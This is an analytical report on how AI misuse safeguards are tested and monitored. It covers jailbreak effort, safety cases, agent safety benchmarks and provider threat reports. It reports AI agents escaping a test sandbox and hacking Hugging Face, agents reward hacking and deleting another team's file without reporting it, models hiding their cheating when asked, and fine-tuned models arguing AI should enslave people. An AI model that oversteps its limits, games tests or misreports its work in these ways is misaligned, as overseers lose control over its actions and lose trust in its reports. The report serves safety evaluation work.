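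That improvement did not extend to every category. Davies (2025), the head of the Institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Developers had concentrated their extra filters on biology. The Institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

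Hacking has since received more attention. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks.

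Anthropic's results for Fable 5 look much stronger. SC Media reported that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Yet a jailbreak led the U.S. government to impose export controls on the model the same month. The public bounty is good evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but it does not rule out serious narrower attacks.

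These figures can't be ranked because the teams had different skills, access and definitions of success. Expert hours also become a worse measure as attacks become easier to automate. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, take repeated attempts into account. In one, an automated attacker reads the model's replies and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Even a model that refuses more than 90% of harmful requests can still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised as jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one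 of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the filters that protect the public service, so the real figure should be lower.

A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how much they matter. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks related to hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

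On this scale, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 by September 2026. Fable 5.1's filters were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, and would continue to block some harmless uses. Readers need both facts to judge the safeguards, because filters can prevent jailbreaks simply by being strict.

### From hours of effort to residual risk

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to bypass might deter a prankster but not a terrorist. A developer therefore has to connect the test result to a threat profile to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, which rests on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, from a control case, which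 rests on the measures that stop people from using such abilities.

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of a control case for an imaginary developer. It makes three main claims:

1. The only way the assistant could raise the risk above the limit is by helping novices along one particular route to large-scale harm.
2. With the safeguards and the developer's procedures in place, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
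3. The safeguards will stay in place.

The evidence for the second claim starts with a red team, whose members try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of trying. It tests account bans separately and adds the time that a banned person would lose. Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed with and without the assistant. The result is

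added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − average chance without any assistant)

Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year. Eighty give up after a month and 20 after six months. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds five months to what would otherwise be a month's work with the assistant. Somebody who persists for six months therefore gets only as far as an unrestricted user gets in one. All these figures are invented:

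| | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.4 |

The assistant adds 3.4 successes a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If the developer's limit is 0.5, the developer can release the model with the safeguards in place.

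A public jailbreak would remove the five-month delay and push the figure back towards 3.4. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and promises to fix the problem, or restrict access, within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after all the safeguards failed, because novices still needed time to do the work.

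That promise depends on misuse being slow, which is probably the argument's most serious limitation. This assumption is plausible for biology, where an attempt may take months, but not for hacking, now that a model can take over a simulated company network by itself. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem.

The first claim has also become harder to defend. In the example, a novice has little or no experience and less than $30,000, but in June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A developer of such a model would need a second case for these groups, which can hire their own jailbreaking experts and might steal the weights. Theft would also defeat the third claim. The example supports that claim with little more than a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

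Another premise is that red team members are more skilled than individual novices. This is easy to satisfy, but a novice only needs to find one method that a skilled person has developed. To account for this, the example lets the red team search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The team could still miss a method that a small group keeps to itself.

The experts' estimates may matter more than the red team's findings. If there are 1,000 attempts a year rather than 100, the safeguarded assistant adds 2 successes, which is four times the limit, and safeguard testing would not reveal the error in the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still more useful than a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak, because a critic can see which number to dispute and how changing it would affect the result.

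### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that some misuse would get past even a perfect safeguard. Their main example is phishing. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the attachment, which isn't shown to the model, so the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

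Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about other categories. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern general biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context later. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email scanners, and that red teams should look for new abilities that defenders need to prepare for.

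They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the person depicted has agreed. Many developers still choose to refuse all intimate images, including consensual ones, whereas refusing all emails would be absurd.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and evidence since 2024 has strengthened this argument for severe categories of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already easy to find, but later trials showed that models can help novices considerably with biology work on a computer, though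 the evidence from laboratories is weaker. A detailed protocol for a dangerous virus is worth withholding from almost everyone, so a developer can test whether the model and its filters withhold it.

For fraud and political deception, the original argument still holds. A low attack success rate on fraud requests shows that the model refuses people who sound like fraudsters. Finding out whether fraud falls also requires testing the bank's payment checks or the email provider's scanner. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself "upstream" and assessment in the context of use "downstream". A company that builds a product on another company's model can use the developer's upstream results but has to do the downstream tests itself.

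A test that grades one request at a time can also miss misuse spread over many requests. If someone combined 40 permitted answers into something harmful over a month, the test would record 40 correct answers and no failures. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for hard limits on what models can do, lists this recombination of harmless pieces as an unsolved problem.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose, though the whole conversation may. The company runs the tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. They are a clear improvement on tests that use single prompts, but they don't cover someone who spreads requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

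To test safeguards against slow misuse, testers could give the red team a harmless project to finish over several weeks instead of a list of forbidden questions. They would record how much of the project the team completed before the company noticed, and whether the company closed the right accounts. The test should also include professionals, such as toxicologists, doing similar work.

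## What misuse tests share with other safety tests

A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous if a criminal uses it to do so or if it does so unprompted. A test of hacking ability gives evidence about both dangers, but many other misuse tests give evidence only about the first.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts severe risks into four areas, partly by who, if anyone, intends harm:

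- Misuse: a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not want, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. For example, it might give answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers can't fault.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
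- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The researchers focus on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that one developer can't supply.

Their definition of misuse depends on the developer's wishes, so it leaves out fraud committed with a chatbot built for fraud.

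### Three orders to an agent

Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent that can read its files, send emails and move money. Its manager gives the agent three orders on different days.

If a landlord tells an AI agent to invent a £200 cleaning charge and bill every tenant, that is misuse. But if the developer trained the agent to refuse fraud and it sends the bills anyway, the agent has arguably also caused harm that it knew its developer did not want, which is DeepMind's definition of misalignment. DeepMind's researchers accept such overlaps, and one of their own examples is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company.

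On Wednesday the manager asks the agent to collect the overdue rent by Friday, and the agent threatens to report the tenants to the immigration authorities. The manager's goal was harmless, but the agent chose a harmful way to achieve it. Whether this is misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the agent knew it was causing harm. DeepMind's researchers use "knowing" very broadly, to include a bias the model learned in training and harm it doesn't try to hide. Testers can look for indirect evidence of what the agent knew, such as its written reasoning or its answer when asked whether such threats are acceptable.

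Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to "clear out the Hendersons' file". He wants it archived, but the agent mistakenly deletes it, along with the evidence in a dispute over the family's deposit. A manager who wanted to destroy the evidence might have used the same words so that he could blame the agent later. A useful test would check whether the agent asks before it deletes anything permanently, since that protects the Hendersons whatever the manager meant.

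### Which risks each test informs

| Type of test | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as hacking | What the model could do for a criminal | What damage it could do unprompted | Whether it is competent at the job |
| Safeguard robustness | How hard it is to get forbidden help | Little, unless the safeguard also checks the model's own actions | Little |
| Behaviour without malicious instruction | Little | Whether it chooses harmful means | How often it does harm by accident |
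| Content safety | Whether users can get prohibited material | Little, because an agent can do damage without writing anything offensive | Whether ordinary users get harmful material they didn't ask for |
| Security of connected tools | Whether an outsider can take over the agent | Whether it can exceed its permissions | How much damage one slip can do |

The table has no column for structural risks because these tests usually examine one system at a time.

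Developers need the last row because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, defences designed for text-only systems don't transfer cleanly to agents with tools.

A hacking test helps assess the risks of both misuse and misalignment, because breaking into a server takes the same skill whether a user requests it or the model does it unprompted. A refusal test is less useful for assessing misalignment because it measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and a misaligned model may cause harm without receiving one.

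An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment isolated from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The models were trying to solve the test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

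Barry (2026), in the article *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, explains that hacking benchmarks and expert assessments had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. Neither those scores nor a perfect record of refusing criminals could have shown whether a model would do it unprompted.

### Whether tests of agents agree

Developers could run fewer safety tests if a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and checks four of them for this pattern, using twelve models.

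AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, that need several tools. ODCV-Bench has 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking an ethical or legal rule. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to indirect prompt injection. These are the results for six of the models, with higher figures meaning less safe behaviour:

| Model | AgentHarm | ODCV-Bench | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
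|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 67% | 40% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 16% | 92% | 42% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They found a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a judgement about which model is safer.

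The AgentDojo column is hard to believe, however. Three leading models followed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, which tests much the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including hidden ones, but such agents should have done badly on InjecAgent too. The pattern would make sense if somebody had accidentally reversed the AgentDojo scores. Recalculating W from the rounded scores of the eleven models with complete results, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. Until someone checks the scores, the headline result is weak evidence that the tests are unrelated.

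The comparison between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, which matters most for separating misuse from misalignment, doesn't depend on that column. The two rankings agree only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm but broke rules in 45% of the workplace runs in ODCV-Bench. Grok 4.20 did badly on both. A developer that relied on AgentHarm alone would have thought Gemini about as safe as Claude Opus 4.6, which broke rules in 12% of the workplace runs.

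AgentHarm's early results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about half of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with one. The 2026 scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much lower, although the scoring may not be identical. Each model attempted only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.4's true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. GPT-5.4 graded every model's answers, including its own. Developers have since released newer models, which could do better or worse.

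The wider catalogue has gaps that affect both kinds of risk. Only 4 of the 40 benchmarks take their main challenge from a user's harmful request, and 6 examine the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. Of the 40, 24 don't measure whether the agent is useful, so they can't detect over-refusal. An agent can also look safe because it lacks the skill to complete an attack, which would no longer protect against misuse or harmful tendencies as the agent improved.

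### Agents that cheat when nobody asks

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often agents do this beside the results of misuse tests:

| Model | Chemical weapons: jailbreak success per attempt | Biological weapons: jailbreak success per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
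|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating figures come from 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one of them in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Nobody had jailbroken the agent or asked it to harm the other team.

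The three models rank in the same order on all three measures, perhaps because a developer that works hard on one kind of safety also works on the others. But three models from two companies are too few to show that one test could replace another, and OpenAI's two have very similar scores. The ranking is different on indirect prompt injection, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. The cheating scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

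The percentages in the table also mean different things. A misuser can keep trying jailbreaks until one works. An ordinary user doesn't try to make an agent cheat, but a company might give its agents a million tasks a month. If they cheated on 0.8% of those, there would be 8,000 incidents. The real number is probably lower, since Gray Swan chose its scenarios to test for cheating and much ordinary work offers no tempting shortcut.

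Other tests have produced very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone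 is therefore weak evidence about a team of agents, where the risk is closer to a structural one.

### How training for one harm can cause another

Misuse and misalignment are also causally linked. Training a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws.

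The retrained model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, giving dangerous advice and arguing that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause this, and the model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant deceiving its user.

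Later work has found a similar effect with cheating. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on cheating that did little harm also cheated in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight, although they may have behaved differently because they recognised the tests as tests. Faisal reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

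This matters to any company that lets customers retrain its models. Screening customers' training data for malicious code is usually meant to prevent misuse, but it may also stop a customer from accidentally producing a model that deceives its users. The company should test retrained models for unprompted misbehaviour as well as for refusal of harmful requests. A criminal who retrains a downloaded model to write malicious software may end up with a model that also deceives him, though that does little to help his victims.

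Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is safer when the user is honest, but it is also more useful to a terrorist. They think developers could in principle align a model without increasing this risk, and they recommend good governance and alignment methods that still limit harm when the user is malicious. A developer that trains a model to follow instructions more closely should therefore repeat its misuse tests, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

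### One result counted twice

Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to attack banks, and that the model won't attack banks unprompted. It supports both claims with the same hacking test, on which the model did badly. This is reasonable, because a model that can't hack is no danger in either case. But it would be a mistake to treat the claims as two independent reasons for confidence, since both depend on the same test result.

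If two claims rested on separate tests, each with an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, both claims would fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but if they rested on one such test, they would fail together 10% of the time. The test might be wrong because the testers didn't get the model's best performance.

The same error can happen on a larger scale in audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* links one risk, the leaking of personal data, to seven outside frameworks, which saves work because an auditor can use one set of results for all of them. But a reader who sees seven frameworks marked as satisfied may not realise that one faulty test could invalidate all seven results. Auditors can prevent this by numbering each test in their report and citing the number beside every claim that depends on it.

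### A test that nobody runs

Suppose the letting agency's manager tells the agent to find out everything it can about a tenant before a court hearing. The agent finds the tenant's email password in an old repair request and reads her messages. The developer's misuse team has checked that the agent refuses requests to break into accounts, but the manager never made such a request. The alignment team has tested whether agents cheat on programming tasks, and regards prying managers as a misuse problem. Both teams have done their jobs competently, but nobody has tested whether the agent would break into an account without being asked.

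The Hugging Face incident involved a similar gap. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the hacking tests, as is normal in capability evaluations. According to its technical report, the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. By switching off safeguards that would stop a criminal, OpenAI had also removed a defence against the models themselves. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model comply with every request in the test while a separate monitor checks for activity outside the test. A monitor that alerts staff need not lower the model's score.

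Safety tests also miss some failures that involve neither a malicious user nor a misaligned model. During a long job, an agent that summarises its earlier notes to save space may lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, yet none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure.

Gaps are easier to see when a list of tests includes the ones that don't exist yet. Eticas's taxonomy, for example, lists leaks of personal data between customers of the same service as a way the risk can arise, and leaves the space for the test empty. A developer could mark missing tests the same way throughout the table of tests and risks, and name one person responsible for each cell.

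### One programme or several

A single evaluation programme would save money, because a simulated company network is expensive to build and both teams need one. It would also let the developer compare results for the same version of a model, which matters when a change that reduces one risk may increase another. Gray Swan already runs 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas, so a company choosing a model can see on one page how well each one resists jailbreaks and how often it cheats. Li and colleagues want researchers to agree on a set of 8 to 10 benchmarks covering all the main risks of agents.

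The main arguments for separate programmes are skill and independence. Misuse testers attack safeguards, and some need to understand viruses or fraud. Misalignment testers have to set up realistic work and avoid influencing what the model does. A biological test may also contain details that few employees should see. A single team could overlook the same problem in every test, which is one reason *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends separating the people who attack safeguards from those who build them. With a single programme, managers might also be tempted to combine all the results into one safety score.

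These arguments apply to different parts of the work, so a developer doesn't have to organise all of it the same way. It makes sense to share the simulated networks, the capability tests and the list of who tests what, but keep separate teams for attacking safeguards and for observing unprompted behaviour. Someone outside both teams should decide which claims the results support.

A small company that builds on another developer's model can't afford two teams. It can start with public results, bearing in mind that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The company should then test how the agent behaves with its own tools, permissions and customers, which no public benchmark covers. The letting agency's supplier, for instance, could give the agent a copy of the files with invented tenants,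 repeat the manager's three orders in different words, and read what the agent sends.

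## Monitoring misuse after release and revising the categories

Testers imitate misusers before a release, but after it some real misusers do things that no threat profile included. NIST AI 800-1 lists monitoring as one of its seven objectives but describes little of the daily work involved.

### From a flag to a changed filter

Software flags suspicious activity and a person reads the conversations. If the conversations show misuse, the company acts on the account, records the incident and tells others who can do something about it. Then it changes a rule or filter to make the same misuse harder. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists nearly the same steps and adds attribution, working out who is behind the activity where the evidence allows. Leads also come from enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources.

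Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a person in Bangladesh who wrote a program to prompt Claude for fake political news. Each batch consisted of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts, and the person rotated through 29 accounts. A single request for a headline looks like newspaper work, so the regular batches were probably better evidence of misuse than any one answer. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed identifying details to the platforms that carried the operation's videos. It expected the person to come back, so it also built detectors for the pattern of behaviour.

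That last step often matters more than the ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

Providers can also learn from many cases at once. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its classifiers as a result. It found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how far they had organised AI to carry out many steps of an attack, and that technical skill no longer separated the two groups. A filter that looks for expert-sounding questions would therefore prioritise the wrong users for review.

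### What a provider can see

A company that runs its own service can usually read what users typed and what the model answered, and link this to payments, login locations and other accounts. Users sometimes openly say who they are. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to disguise themselves but then told Claude where they worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network in which some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

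OpenAI sees much less of what happens next. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify either figure, and scam workers may well exaggerate to their bosses.

Misuse is harder to monitor when users reach a model through an intermediary. Anthropic found one reseller passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. The virologists' platform used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of their requests.

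People also switch between models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to have the status reports edited.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Local models also limit what an account ban can achieve. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so closing the account interrupted the design work but did not shut the platform down.

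### Gaps that NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. It records what practitioners find difficult and leaves solutions to later work.

It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Misuse comes under security, but violations of the terms of service come under compliance, and participants said many organisations do not look for them. Harm spread thinly across thousands of people comes under large-scale impacts, and incident reports capture it badly. A company that gave each category to a different team could easily leave no one in charge of misuse.

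Information about incidents is also poorly shared. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. No central body receives reports, and companies have little reason to publish facts that embarrass them. Privacy is another obstacle, since a log detailed enough to explain an incident may identify the user. Rao and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Clio, its tool for analysing conversations in aggregate, cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

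### What the 2026 threat reports describe

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). OpenAI's February report covers scams, covert influence and an attempt to approach American officials and analysts under false pretences. Both companies choose which cases to report, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

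The hacking cases show the largest change. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rewrote its malicious software whenever security products detected it, though people still set the targets and refined the instructions. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work when suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

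Influence operations achieved less with AI. Investigators rate them on the six-point Breakout Scale, where one means that the activity stays on one platform and reaches no real community. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave two Chinese campaigns the lowest rating because most of their posts drew little or no response.

In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America at five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). AI doesn't seem to explain the higher rating. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they had set up a fake research centre, and that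 much of what it published was original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about social media posts in its February report. Some posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others.

AI gave some of these people new abilities and others mostly speed, depending on what they could already do. The Russian hackers already built their own tools, so they mostly gained speed. A China-based operative who spoke no Arabic used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in a Syrian dialect. This was a new ability for the operative, although an interpreter could have provided it. Engineers in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of programmers to write guidance software for a rocket. Within hours of a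 test launch that apparently failed, they asked Claude what had gone wrong.

In biology, Anthropic judged that one bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, because its filters had confined the work to its weakest models. Another user used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, so the cases do not clearly meet a definition of misuse that requires intent to harm.

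Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth, but there is no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have managed without Claude. The reports still suggest that AI's role in misuse has grown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described criminals adding AI to their existing methods, and in February 2026 Google's threat analysts said they had not seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the hacking operations it described.

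### Why the counts cannot be added

Published figures on misuse count different things, which makes it hard to know how much there is in total. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) gave one of the largest, reporting that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to distil its model. That was an attack on the company's own system, and it involved 18 times as many accounts as Anthropic's year-long hacking study.

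| Source | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking study | Accounts banned in one year | 832 |
| Anthropic, Bangladesh case | Accounts used by one person | 29 |
| Anthropic, Malaysia case | Fake accounts on X run by one election-manipulation platform | About 1,000 |
| The News International | Accounts linked to one distillation campaign | Over 15,000 |
| Huwyler | "Misuse" cases among 133 in the AI Incident Database | 81 |

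The sources also select cases differently. A provider finds misuse of its own models and publishes the cases it thinks instructive. Incident databases collect public reports, so they depend heavily on news coverage and miss misuse that a provider stops without publicizing. The databases also use different criteria. Huwyler's 81 cases come from reports between May 30 and November 17, 2025. The methods section of his paper lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common problems, but the results section ranks misuse first.

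Percentages based on detected misuse may not hold for all misuse. Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic caught used AI to write malware and other attack tools. If malware is easier to detect than, say, research on a victim's staff, the share is lower among all hackers who use AI.

Better detection can raise the number of bans even when misuse is falling. Suppose a provider catches and bans 40% of 1,000 misusers one year and 80% of 750 the next. Bans rise from 400 to 600, although the number of misusers falls by a quarter. A provider that publishes ban counts should therefore say when it changed its detectors.

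Two lists can be combined if somebody matches the individual cases. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both lists

If a provider lists 60 influence operations, a database lists 40, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total, including operations on neither list, is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. Adding the two lists gives only 100. But the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Journalists write about threat reports and databases collect what journalists write, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The formula also requires both lists to use the same definition of "operation", and at present their definitions differ.

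### What 43 specialists expect

Counts of misuse are little help in judging whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues asked 43 specialists from Asia, Europe and North America this question. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, held a six-hour workshop for each of five fields: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

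Participants in every field thought that generative AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can work faster and on a larger scale, and need less skill to make convincing propaganda or deepfakes. Defenders hope to use it to find harmful material, run investigations, answer propaganda, support users and spare moderators some of the worst content. The specialists expected attacks to outpace existing defences at first, and stronger defences to follow.

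Platforms find known child sexual abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which works because the same few hundred thousand images have circulated for years. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for reports of this material received over a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme, and coped only because software could group the copies. A million new AI-generated images would match no known fingerprints and would be much harder to group.

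The study records the informed opinions of people the researchers chose, and most of the gains it describes for defenders are uses that participants imagined. There is some evidence that ordinary people already benefit. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of conversations, and one scammer's conversation may produce a message that reaches thousands of people.

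### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to show the women undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, often where the women and their followers would see them. Some of the pictures were of children.

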